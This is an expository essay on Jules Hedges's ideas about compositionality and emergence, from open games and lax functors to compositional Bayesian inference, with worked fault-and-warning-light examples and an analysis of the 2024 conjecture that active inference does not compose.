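# Jules Hedges on passive and active inference, compositionality and emergence

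## Compositionality and emergence in Hedges's work, 2016 to 2022

In a February 2024 post on the CyberCat Institute blog, Jules Hedges used the names passive and active inference for two ways a system can learn to infer hidden causes from what it observes. In passive inference, the system's model of how causes produce observations stays fixed, and Hedges argued that one can then build the inferences for a large model from those for its parts. In active inference, the system learns the model at the same time, and Hedges and collaborator Toby Smithe conjectured that building inferences from parts then fails.

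Hedges calls the first case compositional and the second emergent. Both words come from Hedges's earlier work on games and open systems, and the 2024 claim is hard to follow without knowing what they meant there.

Hedges is a mathematician and computer scientist who lectures at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow. The Foresight Institute's profile *Jules Hedges* describes Hedges as a pioneer of applied category theory, which uses a branch of algebra about things that can be joined end to end outside pure mathematics. Hedges co-founded the Institute for Categorical Cybernetics (CyberCat), which began as a research network in 2022 and was incorporated as a non-profit in 2024, according to the CyberCat Institute (2025). Capucci (2023), in *A personal prospect of categorical cybernetics*, reports that Hedges coined the phrase "categorical cybernetics" in 2019. By then Hedges had already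 spent several years on open games, a method Hedges originated for building large strategic situations out of small ones.

### The opposite of compositionality

A system is compositional when one can work out the behaviour of the whole from the behaviours of its parts and the way they fit together. For example, a programmer can use a sorting routine in a larger program by knowing what it returns, without rereading its code. In a 2017 blog post, *On Compositionality*, Hedges suspected that compositionality and interfaces are the same thing, since both let people work with an object "after intentionally forgetting how it was built". Hedges also held that nobody can work at scale without compositionality, because a technique that solves one problem may then be useless on a problem ten times larger.

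The post's main thesis, which Squishy Computer's *Compositional components, emergent protocols* quotes at length, is that the opposite of compositionality is emergent effects. Hedges argues that people commonly call a system emergent when it is more than the sum of its parts, and that such a system is not compositional because nobody can understand it from its parts alone. Hedges also claims that emergence obstructs scientific understanding, because science often explains a thing by dividing it into components and translating the explanation to a lower level. That method fails when the components' behaviours do not determine the behaviour of the whole.

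The first of these claims is close to a definition, so there is little to dispute. The second is substantive, and how far it holds depends on how sharply the two kinds of system can be separated. *On compositionality* (2018), an early response on the programming-languages weblog Lambda the Ultimate, questions whether the line is very sharp. Software has "leaky abstractions", interfaces that usually hide their workings but sometimes expose them. The Linux kernel uses a kind of jump between distant points in a program that ought to break compositionality, but this causes little trouble in practice because the kernel's developers follow a strict coding style. So whether a system is compositional can depend on how people use its parts as well as on what the parts are. Hedges's own closing remark in the post, that compositionality is "extremely delicate", is consistent with this.

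### Why games are a hard case

Hedges's examples of emergent systems in the post were biology and game theory. Hedges worked in game theory, the mathematical study of agents whose best choices depend on one another's. In *Compositional Game Theory*, Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016) use the prisoner's dilemma to introduce the difficulty. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

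Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Against a cooperator, defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 2; against a defector, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, when both could have had 2 by cooperating. A single agent choosing both moves to maximise the total would have cooperated, so two players who each maximise their own payoff do not together behave like one maximiser.

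If the same two players play repeatedly, cooperation can also become an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others), even though no single round has a cooperative equilibrium. Ghani and colleagues describe all this as "emergent effects" and call it "somewhat surprising" that a compositional treatment of games exists at all.

### Emergence as laxness

Hedges (2022) gave the exact definition later, in *Emergent effects and contextual behaviours in categorical systems theory*, a talk at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The definition applies to open systems, each with a left boundary and a right boundary where it can join other systems. An observer sees only what happens on the boundaries. Each system f has a set B(f) of boundary behaviours, and a pair (u, v) belongs to B(f) when an observer can see u on the left boundary and v on the right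 boundary at the same time.

Now glue the right boundary of f to the left boundary of g and call the result fg. There are two sets to compare. B(fg) holds the behaviours of the whole. B(f)B(g) holds what one would predict from the parts, namely every pair (u, w) for which some v on the shared boundary has (u, v) in B(f) and (v, w) in B(g). In most situations the prediction is sound:

B(f)B(g) ⊆ B(fg)

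If f can do u together with v, and g can do v together with w, then the composite fg can do u together with w. Hedges advises anyone whose notion of behaviour breaks this rule to try a different notion. The converse often fails. An emergent behaviour of fg is an element of B(fg) that is not in B(f)B(g).

If the two sets were always equal, B would preserve the joining of systems exactly, and category theorists would call it a functor. When only the containment holds, they call it a lax functor. Every behaviour obtained by combining the parts' behaviours is then a behaviour of the whole, but the whole may also have behaviours that can't be obtained this way.

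Hedges's smallest example is a zig-zag in a graph. A graph is a collection of points with lines between them, and its behaviour is the set of connections it makes from its left boundary to its right. In the example, two graphs, f and g, share a boundary that includes the points a, b and c. L is the only point on the far left, and R is the only point on the far right.

| | Lines | Left-to-right connections |
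| --- | --- | --- |
| f | L to a, b to c | (L, a) |
| g | a to b, c to R | (c, R) |
| Prediction B(f)B(g) | | none |
| fg | all four | (L, R) |

A path runs from L through f to a, through g from a to b, back through f from b to c, and through g from c to R, so the whole connects L to R. But f connects L only to a, g connects only c to R, and a and c are different points, so B(f)B(g) is empty and (L, R) is emergent. B(f)B(g) misses the path because the line between b and c has both ends on the same side of f, and B(f) has no entry for such a line. *Obstructions to Compositionality* (Puca, Hadzihasanovic and colleagues, 2023) works through the same example in full.

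If the same path is cut at the single point a, with the line from L to a on one side and everything else on the other, the parts correctly predict the connection. In an online discussion in April 2021, Hedges made the general point that an emergent effect belongs to a system together with a choice of how to divide it. Eigil Rischel observed in the same discussion that the zig-zag is no longer emergent under a richer kind of relation, one that can also express links between points on the same side. Hedges granted that the problem was then probably stuck until a better example turned up, and that good examples are surprisingly hard to find.

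This weakens the 2017 thesis somewhat. The zig-zag prevents explanation by parts only when too little has been recorded about the parts. Other emergent effects may be harder to explain this way, and recording the extra information may take a lot of work.

Hedges calls graphs a toy example, and the talk also lists some cases closer to practice under the heading "Better but handwaved examples". In high-frequency electronics, signals jump between components that are physically close but far apart in the circuit's logical layout. Catastrophic failures can cascade between neighbouring components in a similar way. The remaining case is a system containing an agent that reasons about its situation "instead of passively reacting". The slides give this one line and no mathematics, though the prisoner's dilemma fits well enough, because what a player does depends on what the move will bring about elsewhere.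 In the talk, "passively" contrasts with reasoning, whereas passive inference in the 2024 post is inference with a fixed model. The 2024 post also doesn't define a set B(f) for learning systems, and Hedges's description of active inference as emergent there refers to the 2017 blog post.

### Behaviour that depends on context

Open games deal with the problem by recording what each component does in every possible context. A context is everything around the component that affects how it behaves or how well it does. Hedges, writing for the CyberCat Institute (2024), pictures a context as a diagram with a hole into which the system fits. When two systems join, each becomes part of the other's context.

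A game's context consists of a state, which represents what has already happened, and a continuation, a function that maps each move to the payoff that will follow. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player is then a very simple component whose only rule is to choose the move with the highest payoff, given a continuation. The later work on Bayesian inference also uses this pair of state and continuation.

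If the second player is fixed at "cooperate", the first player's continuation gives 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. The rule picks defecting, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. If the second player is fixed at "defect", the continuation gives 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and the rule picks defecting again. The same holds with the players swapped, so mutual defection is an equilibrium. The equilibrium of the whole game can therefore be derived from two one-player rules and the contexts that the players create for each other.

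The 2022 talk states the general law. Write ⟨c|f⟩ for the behaviour of f in context c. Then

⟨c|fg⟩ = ⟨g\*c|f⟩⟨f\*c|g⟩

where g\*c is the context that f faces once g counts as part of the surroundings, and f\*c is the context that g faces once f does. In the zig-zag, the surroundings of f now include g's line from a to b, so f in context connects L to a, b and c. In the same way g in context connects all three of those points to R. The two behaviours match, and the missing connection appears.

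The law comes with a condition that an empty system, a bare boundary with nothing in it, must do nothing in any context. Even this small case poses a problem, because if the surroundings join a to b, the bare boundary will seem to connect a to b as well. On a slide titled "How maybe to do reachability", Hedges proposes counting a path only if it has length zero or takes at least one step inside the system itself, and adds that a proof would need some fiddly combinatorics.

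The more serious catch is computational. An ordinary functor normally yields a fast divide-and-conquer algorithm, which solves the parts and then combines the answers, in time proportional to the size of the system. Hedges warns that the contextual kind "do not yield efficient algorithms". By the law above, finding the context of either f or g means taking in the other, so neither part can be finished on its own. Hedges calls this the "fundamental bamboozle of open games". It is how the theory can claim compositionality for equilibria without implying that P = NP, the proposition (which few computer scientists believe) that every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Contexts restore explanation by parts, but they do not by themselves let people work at scale, which was the promise of compositionality in 2017.

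### Measuring emergence

Hedges has asked other category theorists how to describe the degree of emergence in a system. This "grand challenge" is to find, for a given lax functor, a mathematical object that usefully describes how it falls short of being exact. Puca and colleagues, who credit Hedges with first suggesting their approach, attach an ordered set of obstructions to each join, and the zig-zag has exactly one. Another attempt came after a workshop on the subject that Hedges and Matteo Capucci organised near Oxford in November 2023, which Bumpus (2023) recalls. In *How Nice is this Functor?*, Bumpus, Fairbanks and colleagues (2024) use homology, the algebra that mathematicians use to detect holes in shapes, to construct groups that vanish if and only if certain lax functors are exact. Their functors record in how many ways two behaviours can occur together, whereas Hedges's B records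 only whether they can. The method works indirectly, through an older theorem, and they write that finding a group that measures laxness directly "has proven to be an elusive task so far".

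## Inference in a fixed model, part by part, 2019 to 2024

Passive inference, in which the model stays fixed, is better behaved than open games. Its parts also have contexts, but one can complete inference on them one at a time, in the right order.

### Kernels and their inverses

The building block is a Markov kernel, a conditional probability distribution viewed as a map from an input to a random output. A kernel φ from X to Y gives, for each x in X, a probability P(y|x) for every y in Y. Suppose x records whether a machine has a fault (x = 1) or not (x = 0), and y = 1 means that it overheats. Two probabilities then determine the whole kernel, such as 0.9 that a faulty machine overheats and 0.2 that a sound one does.

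Now add a warning light. Let ψ be a kernel from Y to Z, where z = 1 means that the light is on. It comes on with probability 0.8 if the machine overheats and 0.1 if it doesn't. The composite kernel φ;ψ runs from faults to lights, and one calculates it by adding up over the possible values of y:

P(z|x) = Σ_y P(y|x) P(z|y)

For a faulty machine this gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. The formula assumes that a fault affects the light only through the heat.

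A prior π is a distribution on X that represents what someone believes before observing anything. If a fifth of machines are faulty, then P(x=1) = 0.2. Running π through φ gives the pushforward π;φ, the corresponding belief about overheating.

Inference goes the other way. For an observed y, Bayes' law gives the updated belief, or posterior:

P(x|y) = P(y|x) π(x) / (π;φ)(y)

Doing this for every y produces another kernel, from Y to X, called the Bayesian inverse of φ with respect to π and written φ†π. The notation includes the prior because a different prior gives a different inverse. In the CyberCat Institute post, Hedges says that Bayes' law is linear in the observation but nonlinear in the prior, and attributes the difficulty of Bayesian inference to this nonlinearity.

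### The chain rule

If only the light is visible, one needs the inverse of φ;ψ. The Bayesian chain rule builds it from the inverses of the two parts:

(φ;ψ)†π = ψ†(π;φ) ; φ†π

In words, first infer y from z, then infer x from y. The inverse of φ uses the original prior, and the inverse of ψ uses the prior pushed forward through φ. To prove the rule, write out both inverses with Bayes' law and add up over y:

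Σ_y [P(z|y) (π;φ)(y) / (π;φ;ψ)(z)] × [P(y|x) π(x) / (π;φ)(y)]

The factor (π;φ)(y) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The remaining sum of P(z|y) P(y|x) over y is P(z|x). Multiplying this by π(x) and dividing by (π;φ;ψ)(z) gives Bayes' law for the composite.

Suppose the light is on:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push the prior forward | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 | P(y=1) = 0.34 |
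| Invert ψ at z = 1 | 0.34 × 0.8 / (0.34 × 0.8 + 0.66 × 0.1) | P(y=1\|z=1) = 0.805 |
| Invert φ at y = 1 | 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.34 | P(x=1\|y=1) = 0.529 |
| Invert φ at y = 0 | 0.2 × 0.1 / 0.66 | P(x=1\|y=0) = 0.030 |
| Chain the inverses | 0.805 × 0.529 + 0.195 × 0.030 | P(x=1\|z=1) = 0.432 |
| Direct calculation | 0.2 × 0.73 / 0.338 = 0.146 / 0.338 | P(x=1\|z=1) = 0.432 |

Inverting ψ with an even prior on y instead of the pushed-forward prior would change the result to 0.889 at the second step and 0.474 at the end.

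The rule closely resembles the one behind backpropagation, the method that trains neural networks by passing errors backwards through their layers. Write Jᵀx(f) for the transposed matrix of derivatives of a function f at the point x, which carries an error at the output of f back to its input. Then, again in order of travel,

Jᵀx(f;g) = Jᵀf(x)(g) ; Jᵀx(f)

Here the point x moves forward to f(x) before the errors move back, just as the prior π moves forward to π;φ before the observation moves back. Hedges calls this general method of computing posteriors "deep inference", after deep learning.

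### Where the rule came from

In the acknowledgements of the doctoral thesis *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (2022), Smithe describes noticing at a 2018 workshop on open games that the games had the same abstract structure as predictive coding, a theory of how the brain compares its predictions with its input. Hedges conjectured the chain rule in 2019 while talking to Smithe, who proved it a few months later. *Bayesian Updates Compose Optically* (Smithe, 2020) gives the short calculation above for finite distributions, then a more abstract proof that also covers continuous ones.

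Hedges calls the rule "extremely folkloric", says a few people certainly knew it already, and thinks it ought to have been known by the 1950s. In *AutoBayes*, a later paper on building inference from parts, Smithe and Perin (2025) find it easy to verify and "surprisingly ill-known". Hedges was surprised by how little people used it. In probabilistic programming languages, a program describes a random process and the computer infers its hidden inputs. Hedges had assumed that compilers for these languages must use the rule, but found that they treat each model as a single block.

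If an observation has probability zero under the prior, Bayes' law divides by zero. An inverse can do anything with that observation, so two correct inverses may disagree about it. The 2020 theorem therefore guarantees only that the two sides of the chain rule agree with probability one. Braithwaite, Hedges and Smithe (2023), in *The Compositional Structure of Bayesian Inference*, fixed this by letting the set of permitted observations depend on the prior. Their inverses accept only observations that can occur and return only causes that the prior allows. Each kernel that has an inverse then has exactly one, and the chain rule holds exactly. The fix requires these restricted sets to exist in the mathematical setting. They do for finite and Gaussian models, but Braithwaite and colleagues concede that this is "quite a strong assumption in general".

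### Bayesian lenses

A Bayesian lens pairs a forward kernel with a backward kernel for each possible prior. In the lens for φ, the forward kernel has the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, and the backward kernel is the inverse of φ for the given prior. With a prior of 0.2, the inverse gives a belief of 0.529 for an overheating machine and 0.030 for a cool one. With a prior of 0.5, these beliefs are 0.818 and 0.111.

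To join the lenses for φ and ψ, one sends the prior forward through φ to determine which of ψ's backward kernels to use, then sends the observation back through both. The name "lens" comes from databases, where a lens lets a user view one field of a record and write a changed value back. The analogy is loose because writing to a database replaces the old value, while a Bayesian update, as Smithe points out, mixes the old belief with the new evidence.

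The definition doesn't require the backward kernels to be correct. Braithwaite and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since exact inverses usually take too much computation and anyone using the theory in practice will need it to allow approximate ones. By the chain rule, joining two exact lenses gives an exact lens, but the rule doesn't show how to find good approximations or what happens when they are joined.

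### Fitting approximate inverses

The usual approach is variational inference. One chooses a family of candidate inverses φ′π(p), indexed by parameters p, and changes p to reduce some measure of error. The family could be a neural network and p its weights. The second kernel has another family, ψ′(π;φ)(q), with parameters q. The inference is passive because the kernels φ and ψ don't change.

An approximation may be good for some observations and bad for others, so its average error depends on which observations occur. Smithe (2022), in *Compositional Active Inference I*, therefore measured the error in a context, an idea borrowed from open games. The prior takes the place of the game's state, and the continuation k now maps the predicted distribution of outputs to the distribution of observations that come back. If the world behaves as the model predicts, k leaves the distribution unchanged.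 If the observations come from a fixed set of recordings, k returns the distribution of those recordings whatever the prediction.

Suppose the whole chain φ;ψ has prior π and continuation k. Hedges's 2024 post divides the fitting into two problems:

- Fit q, for ψ, with prior π;φ and continuation k.
- Fit p, for φ, with prior π and continuation k′, where k′(σ) = k(σ;ψ) ; ψ′σ(q).

The formula for k′ starts with a predicted distribution σ on Y and pushes it through ψ to get a prediction about Z. Then k turns that prediction into observations, and the current approximate inverse of ψ turns those into beliefs about Y. For the purpose of fitting φ′, everything beyond Y is part of the environment, including ψ and its inverse.

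The parameters q appear in the problem for p, but not the other way round. This is the big difference from the prisoner's dilemma, where each player's continuation depends on the other's move. In passive inference, the fixed kernel φ affects the context of ψ through the prior π;φ, but the inverse still being fitted for φ does not. One can therefore fit q until it converges and then fit p. Hedges says it is easy to prove by "a dynamic programming argument" that this reaches the exact inverse of the whole. Dynamic programming solves a problem in stages, each using the finished answer to the one before.

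The post doesn't write the argument out, but a chain rule for relative entropy supplies it. Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. For an observation z, the rule that Smithe and Perin state comes to this:

total error = KL(ψ′(z), ψ†(z)) + average of KL(φ′(y), φ†(y)) over y drawn from ψ′(z)

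The priors are left out for readability. The first term contains q but not p, so one can drive it to zero by fitting q alone. The values of y in the second term then come from the exact posterior. Driving that term to zero makes φ′ exact for every y that can arise, and by the Bayesian chain rule the two exact inverses compose to the exact inverse of φ;ψ.

*Approximate Inference via Fibrations of Statistical Games* (Smithe, 2023) shows that the equation for total error holds for the joint belief about x and y, but generally fails if one averages y out and keeps only the belief about x. Averaging can reduce the error but can't increase it, so the sum is an upper bound on the error in the belief about x, which is the error people usually care about. If the sum is zero, that error is zero too. In the machine example, suppose φ′ is exact but ψ′ wrongly gives overheating a probability of 0.6. The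 probability of a fault then comes out as 0.330 instead of 0.432. The joint error is 0.111 (using natural logarithms), while the error in the belief about x alone is only 0.022.

The argument makes two large assumptions: that the families contain the exact inverses, at least for the observations that occur, and that the fitting finds them. If φ′ had to give the same belief about a fault whether or not the machine overheated, the best single value by this measure would be 0.358 even with q perfectly fitted, well short of 0.432. Fitting in order may also miss the best available pair when the families are too small. A slightly worse ψ′ might produce fewer of the values of y that φ′ handles badly, but someone who fits q alone has no reason to look for it.

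Relative entropy also contains the exact inverse, which can't be computed in practice. People instead minimise variational free energy, which is relative entropy plus the surprisal of the data under the model. While the model is fixed, each fitting problem's own parameters don't affect its surprisal term, so the same parameters minimise both quantities.

Hedges and Smithe also conjecture that the procedure converges when p and q change asynchronously. This would matter a great deal for long chains, because all the parts could train in parallel. The conjecture is plausible because the problem for q never involves p, so q can converge regardless of p, and the problem for p then stops changing. If φ′ can set its belief separately for each y, its targets never change. In the machine example they are 0.529 and 0.030 whatever q is, and q affects only how often each value of y occurs.

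With a restricted family, the targets move. The best single value for φ′ is 0.212 when ψ′ gives overheating a probability of 0.6, and it rises to 0.358 as q converges, so p has to keep adjusting. A proof would have to show that p can't get stuck, for instance because an early, bad q hardly ever produced some value of y. As of the 2024 post this was still a conjecture, and Hedges's next step was to build small prototypes of passive inference to test whether the theory worked in practice.

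### Costs, and what gets lost side by side

To invert ψ, one first needs the pushforward π;φ, which can be as hard to compute as the original problem. If Y consists of thirty yes-or-no variables, a full table of π;φ has about a billion entries. It is easy to draw samples by running φ on samples from π, but a backward kernel that takes a prior as input needs a compact description of that prior. Smithe and Perin consider pushforwards about as hard to compute as exact inversions and expect people to approximate them too. Approximating the pushforward again means inverting ψ at the wrong prior, the mistake that earlier turned 0.432 into 0.474, although a good approximation would make the error smaller.

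Normalisation, the division that makes a set of probabilities add up to one, also makes inference by parts harder. The division by 0.338 in the example is one case. Jacobs, Széles and Stein (2025), in *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality*, call normalisation "typically highly non-compositional" and the main challenge for inference by parts. The Bayesian chain rule avoids this problem through a lucky cancellation. For more complicated networks, Jacobs and colleagues draw a box around whatever still needs normalising and give rules for moving pieces out of it. Their new rule removes the box when every outcome inside has a probability above zero. In one example, they reduce eight linked variables in a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine, to a small function that takes the value of one variable and returns the probability of the top event, which is either 1/8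 or 0.

The last limit is a real failure of compositionality. When two kernels sit side by side, each with its own input and output, inverting them separately loses any correlation between their inputs, because each inverse uses only the prior for its own input.

An example is a pair of fair coins that always agree. Someone reports on the first coin and is wrong 10% of the time, and nobody reports on the second. If the report is heads, each coin is heads with probability 0.9, because they agree. The separate inverses give the correct probability for the first coin but leave the second at its prior of 0.5, because there is no evidence about it. Together they imply a 50% chance that the coins disagree, which has probability zero under the prior.

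Smithe and Perin call this kind of composition "lossy" and show that, for the standard measure of entropy, mutual information measures the loss. Mutual information is how much one variable tells us about another. For the two coins it is one bit, the most that two fair coins can share. Passive inference is therefore fully compositional in sequence but only laxly compositional in parallel.

The loss can also make inference fail in a chain. Suppose the coins agree because a kernel earlier in the model copies one coin toss into both. The separate inverses would send pairs of coins that disagree back to that kernel, whose inverse is undefined for them because they have probability zero. Braithwaite and colleagues illustrate their theory by estimating the transition probabilities of a Markov chain, a process that moves at random from state to state. Their model copies values and runs kernels side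 by side in this way. Inverting correlated pieces together as one larger part gives the right answer, but if most of a model's variables are correlated, that part may be most of the model.

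## Learning the model at the same time: the 2024 conjecture and the 2025 analysis

Many systems cannot start from a fixed model, so they have to learn how causes produce observations while inferring causes from observations. Machine-learning researchers call these systems autoencoders. Learning and inferring at the same time is active inference in Hedges's sense, and Hedges and Smithe expect inference by parts to fail in this case.

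### The conjecture

The CyberCat Institute post replaces the fixed kernel φ with a learned one, φ(p), and supposes that φ(p) converges to φ. Hedges and Smithe think that even then it is not the case that

ψ′(π;φ(p))(q) ; φ′π(p) → (φ;ψ)†π

In words, the model can become correct while the composed inferences do not become the exact inverse of the whole. ψ is still fixed here, so the conjecture is that learning one of the two kernels is enough to cause this failure. Hedges also says informally that a system that learns in this way "can fail to converge to true beliefs", even if the environment is stationary, meaning that its probabilities never change. The claim is only that failure is possible, so a single example would prove it, and successes in other cases would not refute it. The post gives neither a proof nor an example.

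The reason it gives is that ψ′ depends nonlinearly on φ′(p). This may be a slip, because in the formula ψ′ depends on the forward kernel φ(p), through the prior π;φ(p). Or Hedges may mean that one set of parameters p controls both the kernel and its approximate inverse. Either way, one can no longer finish fitting q before starting on p, because each part's context now depends on what the other is still learning, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

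### A moving target

The machine with the warning light illustrates the coupling. The true probabilities of overheating are 0.9 for a faulty machine and 0.2 for a sound one. Suppose that, partway through training, φ(p) gives 0.6 and 0.4. It then predicts that 44% of machines overheat, when the true figure is 34%. If ψ′ fits that prior, it assigns a probability of 0.863 to overheating when the warning light is on, when the correct value is 0.805.

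Now let φ(p) and its inverse reach their correct final values, but leave ψ′ where it was. With the light on, the belief in a fault is

0.863 × 0.529 + 0.137 × 0.030 = 0.461

The correct value is 0.432. Refitting ψ′ repairs the error completely, so the example illustrates the coupling and does not prove the conjecture.

It is hard to get a lasting error this way. As φ(p) settles, so does the prior it supplies, and the target for ψ′ settles at 0.805. If ψ′ can set its belief separately for each state of the light, and the fitting continues, it should reach that value. A counterexample that respects Hedges's premise therefore needs another source of error, such as training that slows too early or gets stuck, or a family for ψ′ that is too small to contain the exact inverse. A family that small would spoil passive inference as well, though.

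### Errors that last

The premise that φ(p) converges to φ is strong, and the post doesn't specify the signal that trains φ(p). If an engineer regularly opened machines and recorded both faults and heat, φ(p) could learn from those records without using ψ′. But if only the light is visible, φ(p) has to learn from the overheating that ψ′ infers using the prior from φ(p). Lasting failure seems to need this kind of feedback. The post doesn't make this argument, but two calculations with the machine support it.

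For the first, the learner starts again with φ(p) at 0.6 and 0.4. It refits both inverses exactly, then refits φ(p) to the faults and overheating that they infer, and repeats. This is expectation-maximisation, a standard method that Smithe and Perin include among their examples. Here it settles at 0.493 and 0.302. The model then predicts exactly the right frequency for the light, 33.8%, but its belief in a fault when the light comes on is 0.263, far from 0.432. Any φ(p) that makes 34% of machines overheat predicts the light equally well, so observing the light alone cannot identify the true one. A learner that treated the model as a single block would have the same difficulty, because the difficulty comes from the data. Hedges's premise rules this case out.

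For the second, suppose ψ′ must give the same belief about overheating whether the light is on or off. With the true model held fixed, the best it can do is 0.278, which is too low but doesn't change. Now let φ(p) learn from ψ′, starting from the true values of 0.9 and 0.2. Because ψ′ underestimates the probability of overheating, φ(p) falls, and the lower prior then reduces ψ′ further. Each round cuts the odds of overheating by about a quarter, for both faulty and sound machines. After ten rounds φ(p) has fallen to 0.325 and 0.013, and both values are approaching zero, which would mean that machines never overheat, although a third of them do.

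This is a lasting false belief in a stationary environment, and a fixed model would have prevented it, but it doesn't establish the conjecture. φ(p) moves away from φ, but the division into parts doesn't cause this. With ψ′ so restricted, the false model has a lower average free energy than the true one (0.848 against 0.938), so a learner that minimised the whole loss at once would also learn the false model. To show that composition fails, we would need a case in which learning the whole at once succeeds but learning the parts separately does not.

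### The free energy composes

Smithe and Perin's 2025 paper on variational free energy helps identify where such a case might be found. Variational free energy is the surprisal of the data under the model plus the error of the approximate inverse.

In the 2023 paper on statistical games, which are Bayesian lenses with a loss attached, Smithe had shown that free energy, unlike relative entropy, composes only laxly, because adding the free energies of the parts involves double counting. The free energy of ψ includes the surprisal of the light, and the free energy of φ includes the surprisal of the overheating, which is hidden inside the composite and shouldn't count as an observation. With exact inverses and the light on, the composite has a free energy of 1.085 (in natural logarithms), while the parts add up to 2.034.

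Smithe and Perin acknowledge that the earlier definitions "don't yield the well-behaved compositional structure" of the new ones. Their remedy is to split the loss into an energy, which measures how badly a kernel predicts its output, and an entropy, which measures how spread out the approximate inverse is. Each kernel also leaves the prior out of its own loss:

Fφ(π, y) = average of −log P(y|x) over x drawn from φ′π(y), minus the entropy of φ′π(y)

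Energies simply add. Entropies add once one has averaged over the hidden variable. Together they give a chain rule for free energy:

Fφ;ψ(π, z) = E[Fφ(π, y)] + Fψ(π;φ, z)

where E is the average over y drawn from ψ′. The prior becomes one more component at the start of the chain, with its own loss of −log π(x). In the machine example the prior contributes 0.822, φ contributes 0.127 and ψ contributes 0.135, which is 1.085 apart from rounding.

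Nobody then has to derive the loss of a large model by hand. Smithe and Perin conclude that one can optimise a complex model by optimising its parts, provided the right information passes forward and back between them.

### The gradients are lax

That proviso matters once the parts have parameters. Let p control φ and its approximate inverse, and let q control ψ and its approximate inverse. Both parameters then affect both terms of the chain rule:

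| Term | Direct effect | Effect through the other part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E[Fφ(π, y)] | p, through φ(p) and φ′(p) | q, through the values of y that ψ′ supplies |
| Fψ(π;φ(p), z) | q, through ψ(q) and ψ′(q) | p, through the prior π;φ(p) |

Training usually follows the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each parameter. Differentiating Fφ by p and Fψ by q separately gives the direct effects but misses the cross-terms, which make up the last column. Smithe and Perin call the assignment of gradients lax because combining the parts' gradients need not give exactly the gradient of the whole. They do not regard this as a serious obstacle and say an implementation can account for it mechanically.

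The cross-terms can be large even when the model is fixed. Suppose φ and ψ stay at their true values, the prior π counts as part of φ's loss, and each loss is minimised separately. Nothing in Fψ penalises an unlikely y, so ψ′ settles at 0.889, the answer for an even prior, and the final belief in a fault is 0.474. Fψ leaves out the loss that φ would incur for each value of y, which is 1.079 if the machine overheats and 0.416 if it doesn't. When those two numbers are added to the loss for ψ, ψ′ settles at the correct 0.805. This supports Smithe and Perin's reply, because the missing information is small and already available from φ. The older free energy had the opposite trade-off, since fitting ψ alone gave the right answer but the separate losses didn't sum to the total loss.

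The effect of p on Fψ, by contrast, occurs only in active inference, since φ never changes in passive inference. It is also the closest thing in the 2025 paper to Hedges's stated reason. When φ(p) changes, ψ′ receives a different prior and makes different inferences, and a separately computed gradient for φ omits this effect. The omission is harmless if ψ′ already minimises the whole loss, because a slight change in ψ′ then makes no difference to the loss to first order. This is why expectation-maximisation can hold the inferences fixed while it improves the model. If ψ′ is imperfect, the omitted term need not be zero, and leaving it out could push φ(p) in the wrong direction. A search for a counterexample should therefore probably start with imperfect inverses.

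How strongly this supports the conjecture depends on what "compositional" allows. If each part may use only its own loss, laxness makes failure more plausible. If the parts may also exchange cross-terms, they can compute the same gradient as the whole, so they fail only where training the whole would fail. It is unclear from the post which is meant. In either case, the 2025 paper doesn't settle whether learning converges, because a learner can omit terms and still reach the right answer, or follow the full gradient and get stuck.

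### A learning rule that does compose

An earlier theorem looks at first like a refutation. In *Compositional Active Inference II*, Smithe (2022) studied systems that learn a model and its inferences together, under the name "Hebb-Laplace doctrine". Each kernel predicts an output of θh(x) plus Gaussian noise, where h is a fixed function and θ is a matrix of adjustable weights. The system stores θ and its current best guess about x, and each observation adjusts both. θ changes in proportion to the prediction error multiplied by h(x). This resembles Hebb's rule in neuroscience, where the connection between two neurons changes according to how their activity correlates.

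The theorem states that joining the update rules of two parts gives exactly the update rule of the joined model. Learning both things at once can therefore be compositional, at least for this class of kernels. The theorem does not cover what the rules converge to, so rules that compose exactly can still settle on a false belief. The derivation also differentiates each part's loss only with respect to that part's own parameters, so it omits the cross-terms that Smithe and Perin later identified. The updates that compose exactly therefore seem to be the isolated ones, which in general do not follow the gradient of the whole loss.

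The 2022 paper also notes that people typically make the weights learn more slowly than the beliefs. In the machine example, this would give ψ′ time to catch up before φ(p) had moved far. The version in the doctoral thesis uses one speed for both, which Smithe calls "notably suboptimal" for biological and mathematical reasons. Smithe argues that a change in θ should also move the current belief. A similar mechanism in the machine example would move ψ′ from 0.863 towards 0.805 as φ(p) improved, with no separate refitting. Smithe left the geometry needed for this to future work.

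### Status, and the hope for intelligence

As of December 2026, neither a proof of the conjecture nor a counterexample seems to have appeared. The prototypes of passive inference that Hedges planned do not seem to be public either. In March 2026, the Cybercat Institute's *Archive of category 'AI'* still contained only the February 2024 post. Smithe and Perin also left implementing their framework for later.

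Hedges gives two reasons for wanting to build such systems even if they sometimes get the wrong answer. The first is that they might run fast in practice, which Hedges says remains to be seen. The second is the hope that, if learning of this kind is emergent, interactions between the parts might be the source of intelligence and creativity, because "there aren't many other places that they could be hiding". Hedges calls this optimistic and admits that neither collaborator yet knows how the emergent learning behaves.

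The hope doesn't follow from the conjecture. A failure to compose means only that the whole does something we can't derive from its parts, which may be useless or harmful. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, one of the original examples of an emergent effect, leaves both players worse off than if they had both cooperated.

The argument by elimination is also weak. Backpropagation obeys an exact chain rule, and people have used it to train networks that do much of what is normally called intelligent, including the transformers whose sequence prediction Hedges admires in the same post. Hedges could answer that nobody can work out a trained transformer's behaviour from its layers. That may well be true, but then the emergence lies in the trained network's behaviour, and a learning rule that composes exactly was enough to produce it.

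A direct test would be to train the same system with and without the cross-terms and see whether omitting them ever produces something useful that the full gradient does not.

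## Friston's active inference and agents built from parts, 2024 to 2026

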